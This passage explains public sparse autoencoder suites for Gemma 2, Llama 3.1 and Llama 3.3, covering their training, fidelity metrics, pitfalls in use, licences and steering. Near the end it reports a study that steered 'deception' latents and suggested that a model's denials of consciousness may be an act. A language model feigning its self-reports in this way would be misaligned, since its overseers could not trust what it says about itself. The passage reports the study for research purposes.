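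Fast disks matter because an SAE is so small that it processes its data very quickly. One training step for an SAE with 131,072 latents took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. A batch of 4,096 vectors from the 9B model is about 59 megabytes, so the disks had to deliver about 1.3 gigabytes per second to a single training run. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. To avoid reading the same data repeatedly, all the runs at one site drew their batches from shared servers. When a run fell behind, the servers could go back through the data, so different SAEs at the same site were not necessarily trained on the same tokens in the same order.

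The whole project used over 20% as much compute as the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. According to the announcement by Lieberum and colleagues, this was about 15% of the compute Google used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting one part of that training.

### Fidelity by site, width and language

Lieberum and colleagues tested the SAEs on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens each and found the highest delta loss on the residual stream. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a prediction loss of 3.05 with the residual-stream SAE of width 16,384 at layer 12 of the 2B model, compared with 2.94 without it. This delta loss of 0.11 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 10% lower on average. The page's score of 0.99 out of 1, like the 98.2% for GPT-4, makes the SAE look better than it is, because the score is measured against zeroing the activations,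 which raises the loss to 12.44.

The error also depends on a token's position in the text. It is close to zero on the first few tokens and climbs quickly. For attention outputs it levels off after about 100 tokens. For MLP outputs it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly, perhaps because MLP blocks do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. On the residual stream it keeps rising for longer. Testing a dictionary only on short prompts will therefore understate its error on long documents.

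To study width, the team trained a series of SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents at one layer of each of the two smaller models, using the same sparsity coefficients. Wider SAEs reconstructed better at a given L0, and most of their latents fired more rarely. Some of the extra latents reflect feature splitting rather than new concepts. In feature splitting, several more specialised latents in a wider SAE replace one latent in a narrow SAE, as happened with San Francisco in the Claude dictionaries.

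One possible cause is the sparsity penalty. Suppose "electric" and "car" each have a latent. A passage about electric cars then incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a single latent for "electric car" would incur only λ. A wide SAE can therefore reduce its loss by using latents for common combinations like this, without covering anything that the narrow one missed. Lieberum and colleagues say it is unclear whether that makes wide SAEs more or less useful in practice.

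At the other extreme, a few latents fire on more than 10% of all tokens, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that they made up less than 0.06% of any SAE they tested. In an SAE with 131,072 latents, 0.06% is 78 latents, which together would add about 8 or more to the L0. TopK SAEs also have these frequent latents. Gated SAEs, an earlier DeepMind design that determines whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it fires, have fewer of them. For Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind added a training penalty on such latents.

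Lieberum and colleagues compared delta loss across parts of The Pile, a public text collection. It was lowest on formulaic, school-style mathematics problems and highest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They suspect the high loss on Europarl arose because the SAEs were trained on mostly English text. Anyone who uses Gemma Scope on, say, Finnish prompts should first measure delta loss on Finnish text.

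Running both the SAE and the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that halves the memory, made a negligible difference. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the loss more than the SAEs on MLP outputs did. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the opposite on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues did not determine why the results differed, but they list several possible reasons, including that transcoders work less well on larger or more modern models, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders, or that one of the two teams made a mistake in its code.

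### How interpretable the latents are

DeepMind's evidence on interpretability comes from the study that introduced JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared 27 JumpReLU, 27 TopK and 27 Gated SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, spread across three layers, three sites and three sparsity levels. Five people each judged one latent from every SAE without knowing which kind it came from, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly represented a single concept. The distribution of answers was similar for all three kinds.

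That rules out a large difference but not a modest one, because each kind received only 135 ratings. If half were "yes", the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way.

An automated test used many more latents, 1,000 from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote an explanation of each latent from passages on which it fired, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on each token. The researchers computed the correlation between the predicted and true activations. JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly better than Gated SAEs on average, but scores varied far more among latents from the same type of SAE. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the explanation, so an explanation that fit only those passages could still score well. Even an SAE with random weights had an average correlation above zero, though much lower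 than that of the trained SAEs.

Fidelity and lower compute are therefore better reasons than interpretability to prefer JumpReLU. It reconstructed about as well as TopK or slightly better, and it doesn't have to sort pre-activations to find the largest ones. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it a "mild improvement".

### From the base model to the chat model

Nearly all the SAEs were trained on base models, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. To find out how much this matters, Lieberum and colleagues trained six SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model. They had that model write 1,024 answers to prompts from Google's fine-tuning data, then reconstructed its activations with both the base-model SAEs and the new ones.

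The SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss on these answers almost as little as those trained on the instruction-tuned model, but the gap in FVU was wider. The researchers tentatively suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some new chat features that have little effect on the next token. If so, a base-model SAE would largely preserve the model's predictions but miss the chat features, which may be the ones a safety researcher is looking for.

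The comparison also slightly favors the base-model SAEs, because the six new SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining documents with chat-turn markers placed around them. An SAE trained on real chats might have done better. Oddly, a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the loss on the user's part of the conversation. Lieberum and colleagues point out that fine-tuning teaches a model to write good answers but not to predict the user's questions, so an SAE could improve those predictions by accident.

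### Neuronpedia and SAELens

Most people encounter Gemma Scope through Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the latents, or SAELens, a Python library for loading and using them. Other groups built both tools.

Neuronpedia started in 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small, according to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025). An early version was a game in which players wrote over 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 the site turned to hosting data and tools for researchers. Its pages for SAE latents follow the design of Anthropic's feature browser. The site also runs the language models so that visitors can test latents on their own text, because the examples that activate a latent most strongly can mislead, as *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research* points out. Since March 2025 anyone can run a copy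 of the site on their own machines and download its data, which came to more than 4 terabytes at the time.

SAELens, by Joseph Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin, loads a Gemma Scope SAE with one command. A user can then encode and decode activations or insert the SAE into the running model. SAELens can also train new SAEs.

### Reading text with one dictionary

The dictionary in Neuronpedia's demo is a good starting point. It is for the residual stream at layer 20 of the 2B base model and has 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 71. The file holds about 75.5 million numbers and takes up 302 megabytes, which is small enough for a laptop.

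Users should record the full file path of each SAE, because latent 10,004 in one file is unrelated to latent 10,004 in another, and mixing them up gives meaningless results that look valid. SAELens also labels the SAE with an L0 closest to 100 at each location in the model "canonical", but that label doesn't identify the file. Google's download page for the weights, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, includes a warning about small labelling errors and duplicate SAEs.

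The SAE takes the output of layer 20 as its input. In *Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) from Gemma Scope*, Wu (2024) ran the model on the question "Would you be able to travel through time using a wormhole?" and counted the latents with an activation above 1 on each token. Across the question's 13 tokens, the count ranged from 47 to 93 and averaged 72, close to the file's L0 of 71. Comparing these two numbers is a quick way to check the setup.

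On the marker that Gemma's software puts before every text, however, the count was 7,017. Lieberum and colleagues excluded this marker from training, along with end markers and padding, so the SAE never learned to reconstruct it. Including it would raise the average in Wu's example from 72 to 568. It can also distort a search for the strongest latents in a text, because most of them will probably be latents that fire on the marker. Neuronpedia's automatic label for one latent in the 9B model describes it as firing on this marker, even though the SAE was never meant to handle it.

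Some other mistakes are harder to notice:

- TransformerLens, a popular library for reading a model's activations, alters the model's weights by default when it loads them. SAELens' *Usage Guide* recommends loading the model without this processing, since most SAEs expect raw activations. The Gemma Scope transcoders are an exception. They need the weights of one normalisation step merged into the MLP block, and the other changes switched off.
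- Applying a plain ReLU and forgetting the thresholds makes far too many latents active. Neuronpedia's page lists "relu" as the activation function, next to "jumprelu" as the architecture, and the correct calculation uses both.
- When a user sets a latent to zero and puts the reconstruction back into the model, the output changes for two reasons: the missing latent and the SAE's own error. SAELens can add the error back, so that only the latent makes a difference.

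### Testing a label

In Wu's example, latent 10,004 was the most active latent on the tokens for "using", "a" and the first half of "wormhole". It seems to represent time travel, though "using" and "a" are unrelated to that subject. The residual stream at layer 20 carries information about everything earlier in the sentence, so a latent often fires on a token other than the one that explains its activation.

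Automatic labels need checking as well. Neuronpedia shows seven of them for latent 4 in the same dictionary, written by different language models. All concern time, but they disagree about how much the latent covers. Three of the readings lead to different predictions:

| New sentence | "Time durations" | "Units of time" | "Temporal references" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lease runs for three months. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
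| The months went by. | No | Yes | Yes |
| She left on Tuesday. | No | No | Yes |
| The pipe is three metres long. | No | No | No |

A user could find out which label fits best by running a few dozen sentences of each type through the model and reading latent 4's activation on every token. If the latent also fired on the pipe, all three labels would be wrong, and "measurements" might be more accurate. To estimate recall, a user can mark every duration in a new document by hand and count how many activate the latent.

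According to the page, latent 4 fires on 0.11% of a sample of 4.7 million tokens, or about 5,200, of which a visitor sees only a few. The sample comes from a version of The Pile, so the latent may fire more or less often on other text. Its direction raises the scores of "time" and of the Dutch and Indonesian words for time, which suggests that it isn't tied to English. It also raises the score of "flat", which none of the labels explains.

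The labels for a single latent sometimes disagree completely. Neuronpedia displays three labels for one latent in the instruction-tuned 9B model: research methods and biological processes, the Bonferroni correction (a statistical adjustment for running many tests), and the start of a text. At most one of these describes the latent well, and possibly none of them do.

### Steering with the same dictionary

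To steer, Wu added 100 times the decoder direction of latent 10,004 to the output of layer 20 at every token:

x′ = x + 100 d

The decoder directions in Gemma Scope have length 1, so this adds a vector of length 100. This method adds the same amount whether or not the latent is already active, whereas Anthropic's method for the Golden Gate Bridge fixed the latent at a chosen value. Wu used the instruction-tuned 2B model, although the dictionary was trained on the base model, and asked which people find cuter, a poodle or a doodle. The model first described poodles sensibly, then gave the doodle's origin as "Space-travel, time-travel or a blend", depending on the dog's ancestry.

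The result fits the label and shows that a base-model direction can work in a chat model, but it is only one randomly sampled answer to one prompt. A proper test would use many prompts and several strengths, and compare the results with those from random latents at the same strength, since steering strongly enough in any direction makes a model write strange things.

In a second experiment, Wu copied the latent's value from a phrase about space and time travel into the last token of the dog question. The possible next tokens whose scores rose most included "teleport", "space" and "multiverse". This is stronger evidence, because the value came from real text and the scores involve no random sampling.

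### What the licence allows and what is missing

The CC-BY-4.0 licence on the SAE weights lets anyone copy, change and redistribute them, even commercially, as long as they credit the source. Researchers can fine-tune a Gemma Scope dictionary on chats or on another language and publish the result. A product that also contains the language model must comply with that model's separate licence.

Lieberum and colleagues also published Mishax, the tool they used to access Gemma 2's activations, and a tutorial with code for training JumpReLU SAEs. With these and the settings in their report, another group could train similar SAEs, but would have to use public text because Google has not released the text it used. If the new SAEs differed from Gemma Scope's, the group could not tell whether the text or chance was responsible.

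The missing text also limits what users can conclude from the existing weights. Google PAIR, a Google research group that mapped 16,384 Gemma Scope latents, noticed that many concern programming and attributed this to the training data. Nobody outside Google can check that explanation without the data. Users also can't tell why a latent is missing. If they find no latent about Finnish tax law in a dictionary, Gemma 2 may not represent the subject as a single direction, or the SAE may have been trained on too few texts about it.

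## Llama Scope: 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B

On 29 October 2024, three months after Gemma Scope, the OpenMOSS group at Fudan University in Shanghai released *Llama Scope*, a suite for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike Google DeepMind, the group trained its dictionaries on public text. It also published its training code, so outsiders can try to retrain the dictionaries.

### Four positions and two widths

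Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. The group trained dictionaries at four positions in each layer:

- R, the residual stream after the MLP block
- A, the output of the attention block
- M, the output of the MLP block
- TC, a transcoder that predicts the MLP block's output from its input

Each position has one dictionary with 32,768 latents (8 times 4,096) and one with 131,072 (32 times 4,096). With four positions in each of 32 layers, there are 256 dictionaries and about 21 million latents in all. The group calls all 256 of them SAEs, though 64 are transcoders.

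The file names follow the same scheme. On Fudan NLP's download page for *Llama3_1-8B-Base-LXR-32x*, the folder "L8R-32x" contains the wider residual-stream SAE for layer 8 and its training settings. At 16-bit precision, a narrow dictionary takes up about 0.5 gigabytes and a wide one about 2.1, and the whole suite would fill about 344 gigabytes.

Llama Scope has transcoders for every MLP block at both widths, whereas Gemma Scope has them only for its 2B model. But Llama Scope has only one level of sparsity, K = 50, while Gemma Scope offers several at each location. Researchers therefore cannot test whether a result depends on sparsity using the Llama Scope files alone.

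### Three changes to TopK

The group started from OpenAI's TopK method, which keeps the K largest pre-activations on each token, and changed it in three ways.

The first change is to rank latents by the size of their contribution to the reconstruction, instead of by activation alone as ordinary TopK does. When latent i fires, it adds its activation times its decoder direction, f_i d_i, which has length f_i ‖d_i‖. Suppose one latent has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 0.5, and another has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1.2. Ordinary TopK ranks the first latent higher, but Llama Scope ranks the second higher because its contribution has length 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the first.

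TopK SAEs usually avoid this problem by holding every decoder direction at length 1, but Llama Scope lets the lengths vary during training. Users can then restore length 1 without changing the reconstruction by dividing each direction by its length and multiplying the latent's encoder row and bias by that length.

The second change is to start with a large K and lower it to 50 over the first 10% of training. A TopK SAE learns from a token only through the latents that are active on it. In the group's training script, each batch has 2,048 tokens, so K = 50 allows 2,048 × 50 = 102,400 activations per batch. A wide SAE has 131,072 latents, so even if no latent fired twice, many would learn nothing from the batch. A latent that starts in a poor position may never fire. A larger K at the start gives more latents a chance to move somewhere useful.

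An example in OpenMOSS's code repository, *Language Model SAEs*, trains an SAE on the small model Pythia-160M and starts K at 384, half the length of the activation vector. The same proportion in Llama 3.1 8B would be 2,048, or about 4.2 million activations per batch. In *Llamascopium*, the current version of the library, the main Pythia example sets K to 50 at both the start and the end. This switches off the gradual lowering, so users may want to check the setting before they copy newer code.

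The third change comes after training, when a fixed threshold replaces the ranking and turns the TopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. Here is a toy case with two tokens and four latents, where the numbers are contributions f_i ‖d_i‖:

| | Contributions | Kept by TopK with K = 2 | Kept by a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 4, 3, 2.5, 0.3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 2.5 |
| Token 2 | 2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, 0.4 | 2 |

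Both rules keep an average of two latents per token, but TopK drops a contribution of 2.5 on the first token and keeps one of 0.4 on the second. The threshold keeps more latents on the first token, which has more large contributions.

The conversion also lets a user evaluate each latent independently. To check whether latent 10,000 fires under TopK, a user has to compute all 131,072 pre-activations and sort them. Under JumpReLU, the user computes only that latent's pre-activation, which takes 4,096 multiplications rather than about 537 million. Monitoring a few chosen latents while the model runs therefore takes much less compute.

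The thresholds are cruder than those in Gemma Scope, which learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. Llama Scope uses one threshold for all the latents in a dictionary and sets it after training, so the SAE is not trained to work with it. Neuronpedia's *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* therefore lists the architecture of the narrow layer-4 SAE as "jumprelu", even though the group trained it with TopK.

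The threshold is also set for activations at a particular scale. Llama Scope multiplies activation vectors by a constant so that their average length is the square root of 4,096, which is 64. If the raw vectors at some layer had an average length of 16, the constant would be 4. A user who skipped this step would feed in vectors a quarter of the right size, and many latents that should fire would stay below the threshold.

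### Tests of the suite

The group compared its modified TopK SAEs with plain ones that use ReLU and an L1 penalty. The modified SAEs had an L0 of about 50, compared with about 150 for the plain ones, with equal or better fidelity. Explaining an activation vector therefore means examining about 50 latents per token rather than 150.

This comparison is with the oldest method, so it doesn't show that Llama Scope's recipe is better than the JumpReLU training behind Gemma Scope. Repeatability also matters, not just fidelity, and in the GPT-2 experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, ReLU dictionaries were more repeatable than TopK ones. If the same holds for Llama 3.1 8B, some of the gain in sparsity came with a loss of repeatability.

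The group also evaluated how often latents fire and whether each one represents a single concept. The group's code includes tools that have a language model write explanations of latents and then score them, so users can rate the latents they rely on. These scores are only a first check, because even latents from a model with random weights can score highly.

The group also tested the dictionaries on longer contexts and on fine-tuned models, since most people will want to use them on texts unlike those in training. It trained the SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens, while Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000. An average over a long document can hide a rise in error towards its end, and in Gemma Scope the error on the residual stream kept growing with position, so it is worth plotting delta loss by position before studying long documents.

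As with Gemma Scope, users should check FVU as well as delta loss for chat models. An alternative is to train SAEs on conversations from the start, as the interpretability company Goodfire did with an early one for Llama 3 8B.

### What the wider dictionaries add

The group used the two widths to study feature splitting. It concluded from the geometry of the decoder directions that splitting leads to new features as well as finer versions of known ones.

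Cosine similarity between decoder directions is the natural way to distinguish latents produced by splitting from new ones. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so a value of 0.7 between a wide latent and a narrow one is very unlikely to be chance. A wide latent looks like a product of splitting if it and several similar wide latents are close to the same narrow latent, and it looks new if it is far from every narrow latent.

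However, a latent can look new in this sense for reasons other than width. On Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose could match only 30% of latents between two runs of the same width. A second narrow dictionary might therefore also have found some of the concepts that the 131,072-latent dictionary adds. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to train another narrow SAE with a new seed and count how many of the "new" latents appear in it. The suite has one run for each setting, but this experiment is possible because the training text is public.

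### Why the fidelity scores don't match Gemma Scope's

A reader who wants to choose between the two suites might start by comparing their fidelity scores, but the formulas differ. As printed, Llama Scope's explained variance is

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x‖²)

whereas the score that corresponds to Gemma Scope's FVU is

1 − FVU = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

where μ is the mean activation vector. The denominators are related by

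average of ‖x‖² = average of ‖x − μ‖² + ‖μ‖²

so the printed formula gives a higher score whenever the mean is not zero. Suppose the average squared length is 100, of which 60 comes from the mean. The variance around the mean is then 40.

| | Average squared error | Score as printed for Llama Scope | 1 − FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| An SAE | 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Always predicting the mean | 40 | 0.60 | 0 |

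The same SAE scores 0.90 or 0.75 depending on the formula. The second row is more worrying, because a dictionary with no active latents and a decoder bias equal to the mean would score 0.60 on the printed formula despite learning nothing about individual tokens.

Anyone who knows both averages can convert one score to the other:

FVU = (1 − printed score) × (average of ‖x‖²) / (average of ‖x − μ‖²)

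In the example, this gives 0.10 × 100 / 40 = 0.25. The correction depends on the size of the mean, which varies by layer and position, so no single factor works for the whole suite. If the mean accounted for only 5 of the 100, the two scores would be 0.90 and about 0.89.

The repository leaves the ambiguity unresolved. Its evaluation guide describes explained variance as the "proportion of variance in the original activations explained by the SAE". Variance normally means variance around the mean, so this wording matches the second formula rather than the printed one.

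The order of averaging can matter just as much. Suppose two tokens have squared lengths of 10 and 190, and the SAE's squared errors are 5 and 15. Dividing the total error by the total squared length gives 20 / 200 = 0.10, for a score of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. Computing the ratio for each token first gives 0.50 and 0.08, which average 0.29, for a score of 0.71. The second score is lower because it gives the short, badly reconstructed vector as much weight as the long, well reconstructed one.

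This doesn't affect the comparison between TopK and plain SAEs, because both were tested on the same model and a larger denominator raises both scores without changing their order at a given location. But it does mean that the published scores can't be used to rank Llama Scope against Gemma Scope. A researcher could download both suites and apply the same formula to both on the same text, but a lower FVU might still only mean that one model's activations are easier to reconstruct.

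### Retraining from public text

The training text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated public corpus of 627 billion tokens. In the repository, OpenMOSS provides a script for repeating the training, with these settings:

| Width | Training tokens | Learning rate | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.8 billion | 0.0008 | 50 |
| 131,072 | 1.6 billion | 0.0008 | 50 |
| 524,288 (not in the suite) | 3.2 billion | 0.0002 | 50 |

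Most Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, ten times as many as the narrow Llama Scope dictionaries. Shorter training uses much less compute but provides fewer examples of rare concepts. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens would appear about eight times in the training data for a narrow Llama Scope dictionary.

Storage was a smaller obstacle for OpenMOSS than for DeepMind because OpenMOSS ran Llama during training and kept only a buffer of activations. The script sets the buffer to 500,000 vectors, which take up about 4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Saving every vector for one narrow run would take about 6.6 terabytes. The drawback is that the language model has to run again for each new SAE, unless several SAEs train side by side on the same activations. This approach suits a university group with some GPUs and little disk space.

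With the text and code, outsiders can do two things that Gemma Scope doesn't allow. They can retrain a dictionary on the same corpus with a new seed to see how much of the dictionary is due to chance, or keep the seed and change the text. They can also investigate why a latent is missing. If no latent responds to Finnish tax law, a researcher can count how often the subject appears in SlimPajama. A low count would suggest that the SAE's training text had too few examples, while a high count would make it more likely that Llama doesn't represent the subject as one direction.

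The group used 0.8 billion tokens, about 0.13% of the corpus, so the count is only a guide unless the researcher knows which part they used. Meta has not released Llama's training text, so researchers may be unable to find out why the model lacks a concept.

Exact retraining had also become harder by late 2025. The script called a Python file that was missing from the current repository, and the group warned in its README that the examples were outdated. The settings stored with each set of weights partly make up for this. The SAE weights are under Apache 2.0 and the code is under the MIT licence. Both licences permit retraining and commercial use, but Llama 3.1 has Meta's own licence.

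Other researchers have reused Llama Scope's training recipe without its weights. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) trained transcoders in the style of Llama Scope, with K = 32, on late layers of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 3B, as a baseline for a new method. The test removed the subspace of ten latents from the activations and measured how far a classifier's accuracy fell. On toxic comments, Qwen's accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 70.9%. In the other five combinations of model and task, accuracy changed by about one percentage point or less, and it rose in two of them.

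Those small drops could mean that the ten latents missed the concept, or that the model stores it in many places, so removing ten directions has little effect. The experiment is also weak evidence about the released dictionaries, which are for a different model and have a different K.

EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the Pythia models, published TopK SAEs for the residual stream of Llama 3 8B, trained on public RedPajama text. It also released a training library that, like Llama Scope's, computes activations during training. Paulo and Belrose, who work at EleutherAI, compared two runs on this model, and their comparison is the nearest available estimate of how much Llama Scope's wide dictionaries might depend on chance.

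### From Llama Scope to Llama Scope 2

The group's later work deals largely with attention, which transcoders leave out. In August 2025 it reported that many latents in attention SAEs are dead because attention outputs lie mostly in a small part of the activation space. A latent that initially points elsewhere gets pre-activations near zero, so it never ranks among the top K and doesn't get trained. The group's fix, Active Subspace Initialization, starts latents inside the part of the space that the outputs occupy. Llama Scope came out before this fix, so its 64 dictionaries for attention outputs may have fewer working latents than their widths suggest.

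A second line of work replaces the attention block itself. In April 2025, the group introduced Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which breaks an attention layer into many small units, only a few of which are active on each token. Lorsa does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP block. An SAE on the attention output can show that information about a name has arrived at a token, while a Lorsa unit can also show which earlier token it came from.

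Llama Scope 2, which Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-1.7B* page dates to April 2026, combines transcoders and Lorsa modules into what the group calls a Complete Replacement Model. Despite its name, it covers Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba. On Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* page, visitors can generate graphs of the steps behind one of the model's predictions, with circles for transcoder latents and triangles for Lorsa units. A graph made with transcoders alone can show that one token influenced another, but it has no interpretable unit for the attention that carried the influence.

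The group's library, Llamascopium, can now train SAEs, cross-layer transcoders, crosscoders and Lorsa modules, and it can load both the group's dictionaries and Gemma Scope 2. Users can also convert ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs to the SAELens format. The library's training examples use SlimPajama-3B, a public sample, so newcomers can train a small SAE without downloading the full SlimPajama corpus.

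## Goodfire's Llama autoencoders: a hosted service and its closure

OpenMOSS left users to run its SAEs themselves, whereas the interpretability company Goodfire ran SAEs for Llama models on its own servers. People used them first through a chat page and later through an API. Goodfire published the weights of two SAEs in January 2025, and in February 2026 it announced that it had deprecated the chat page and the API. Researchers can still repeat some of the work they did with the service if they recorded details that it had handled for them.

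### SAEs trained on conversations

The chat page opened on 25 September 2024 with an SAE for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. According to Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAE reads the residual stream at layer 19 and uses ReLU with an L1 penalty. The team chose this older method over TopK and JumpReLU to save time and because it worried that those two produce latents that fire very often.

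Goodfire trained the SAE on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. It also tried web text, but those SAEs worked less well on chats. Goodfire suspects that many latents that shape an answer, such as those for its style, fire on the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation, which web text lacks. Mixtures of web text and chats gave more varied latents, but more of them were dead or very rare, and the rest seemed less useful for steering. These are largely the team's impressions, without published figures, but they fit DeepMind's finding that SAEs trained on a base model reconstruct a chat model's activations less accurately.

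On 23 December 2024 Goodfire launched its API, called Ember, for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. The SAE for the 70B model reads layer 50 of 80. Goodfire's pages don't state its width, but the file size gives it away. The residual stream of this model has 8,192 entries, so an SAE with 65,536 latents has

2 × 65,536 × 8,192 ≈ 1.07 billion parameters

in its two matrices. At 32-bit precision they take up 4.3 gigabytes, which is the size of the file. The dictionary is thus only 8 times as wide as the activation vector, like the narrower ones in Llama Scope. Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* gives a reason for staying narrow: in the team's experience, narrower and sparser SAEs are better for steering, though probably worse for classifying text.

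### Searching, inspecting and steering

For each answer, the chat page listed the latents that contributed most to it. Goodfire calculated these contributions with an attribution method like Anthropic's, but measured each latent's effect on the chosen token's score minus the average score of all tokens. A latent that raises every token's score by the same amount doesn't affect what the model writes, and subtracting the average makes its contribution zero.

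Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three more ways to find latents in Ember: searching the labels by meaning, searching for latents that distinguish one set of conversations from another, and Auto Steer, which chose latents and strengths from a short description of the desired behaviour. Users could also see which latents fired on each token of their own text, and export the activations as a table for training a classifier. Edits could depend on how active other latents were. For example, a user could make the model funnier whenever it talked like a pirate, or stop it if the pirate latents became too active.

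The chat page let users steer a latent with a strength between minus and plus the highest activation Goodfire had recorded for it during labelling. A negative strength does more than switch the latent off. It pushes the activation vector in the opposite direction, to a point the SAE itself could never produce, because a ReLU latent's activation is never negative.

Goodfire also found it harder to prevent a behaviour than to cause one, because several latents often fired on similar texts. Raising one was normally enough to produce a behaviour, but blocking it frequently meant lowering several. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this overlap, since two latents at activation 0.5 add as much to the penalty as one at 1.

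Goodfire tested steering strength on the 70B model by asking about the Andromeda Galaxy while increasing the activation of a pirate latent. At 0.4 a few pirate expressions appeared, and by about 0.5 the whole answer was in pirate style. At 0.6 most facts were still correct, but at 1 many were wrong, and the model gave astronomical measurements in knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was false. Claude, which scored the answers for coherence and pirate style, still rated them highly. Evaluations of steering that use a language model as a judge therefore need a separate score for accuracy.

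### What the download contains and leaves out

Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* is dated 10 January 2025, less than three weeks after Ember's launch. Until then, users could see a latent's activations but not its encoder or decoder weights.

| | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 19 | 19 | 50 |
| L0 | Not stated | 91 | 121 |
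| Access through | Chat page | Ember | Ember |
| Weights published | No | January 2025 | January 2025 |
| Licence for the weights | None | Llama 3.1 Community License | Llama 3.3 Community License |
| Latents removed, including dead ones | Share not stated | About 30% | About 3.5% |

Goodfire's list of public models as of September 2026 does not include the SAE behind the original chat page, so no one outside the company can exactly repeat experiments from that page. Goodfire released the other two SAEs under Meta's licences, which carry more conditions than the Apache 2.0 licence of Llama Scope's weights. The announcement gives no FVU or delta loss.

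Goodfire removed latents for harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAEs had learned from the chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M. It offered them to safety researchers who asked by email. The published percentages count harmful and dead latents together, so they don't show how many were removed for harmful content. For the 70B SAE, the combined figure is 3.5%, or about 2,300 of 65,536 latents. Deleting these would have reduced the file to about 4.1 gigabytes, but the published file is larger, so Goodfire probably blanked them and kept the numbering. Llama may still represent a violent subject even if the SAE has no latent for it.

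The labels are missing too. Goodfire put the 70B weights online with a small configuration file and a documentation page, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, which refers readers to Ember for labels. The page for the smaller model, Goodfire's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-SAE-l19*, still did so in August 2026, six months after the company deprecated the API.

### Repeating a study from the weights

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used Ember to study whether a model that claims to be conscious is playing a role. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment, while steering latents with labels such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They reasoned that if the claims were an act, strengthening these latents should produce more such claims.

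Instead, the model said it was conscious in 96% of 50 trials with the latents suppressed and in 16% of 50 trials with them amplified. In each trial, Berg and colleagues steered two to four of the latents together, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 in either direction. They don't conclude that the model is conscious, but they suggest that its denials, rather than its claims, may be an act.

Berg and colleagues also steered six latents one at a time. The study's website gives average rates of "yes" answers of 85% under suppression (strength −0.6), 30% without steering and 10% under amplification (+0.6). The unsteered figure is the same for all six latents and comes from three "yes" answers in ten runs. With so few unsteered runs, the increase under suppression is fairly clear, but the decrease under amplification is not.

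Without Ember, a second group could repeat some of these steps exactly and others only roughly:

| Step | Without Ember |
|---|---|
| Run the model on the same prompts | Possible, since the model is downloadable and the paper prints the prompts |
| Find latents by their labels | Impossible with Goodfire's labels, which are not in the download |
| Steer the same latents | Possible only with their index numbers, which the paper does not give |
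| Use the same strengths | Approximate, because the scale is uncertain |
| Classify the answers | Possible, since the paper prints the instructions for the language model that judged them |

The most serious gap is the missing index numbers. The paper identifies each latent only by its label, and only Goodfire's service connected labels to positions in the weights file. When a user saved a steered model, Goodfire's published code for Ember recorded each latent's index, label and maximum activation, along with the type and strength of the edit. If Berg and colleagues kept such files, publishing them would let others steer the same latents. A script that searches for labels would no longer work, because the service has closed.

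The steering scale is harder to recover. Ember's default edit, "nudge", added a set amount to the activation, as Wu did with Gemma Scope, while "pin" fixed the activation at a set value, as Anthropic did. Suppose a latent's maximum activation is 5 and Ember used the same scale as the chat page, so that −0.6 meant −3. On a token where the activation is 2, nudging would add −3 times the latent's decoder direction, bringing the activation to −1. Pinning would add −5 times the direction, bringing it to −3. Berg and colleagues describe both adding a scaled latent and setting activation values. The shared 30% at strength 0 suggests nudging, because adding zero leaves the model unchanged, while pinning at zero would switch off a different latent each time.

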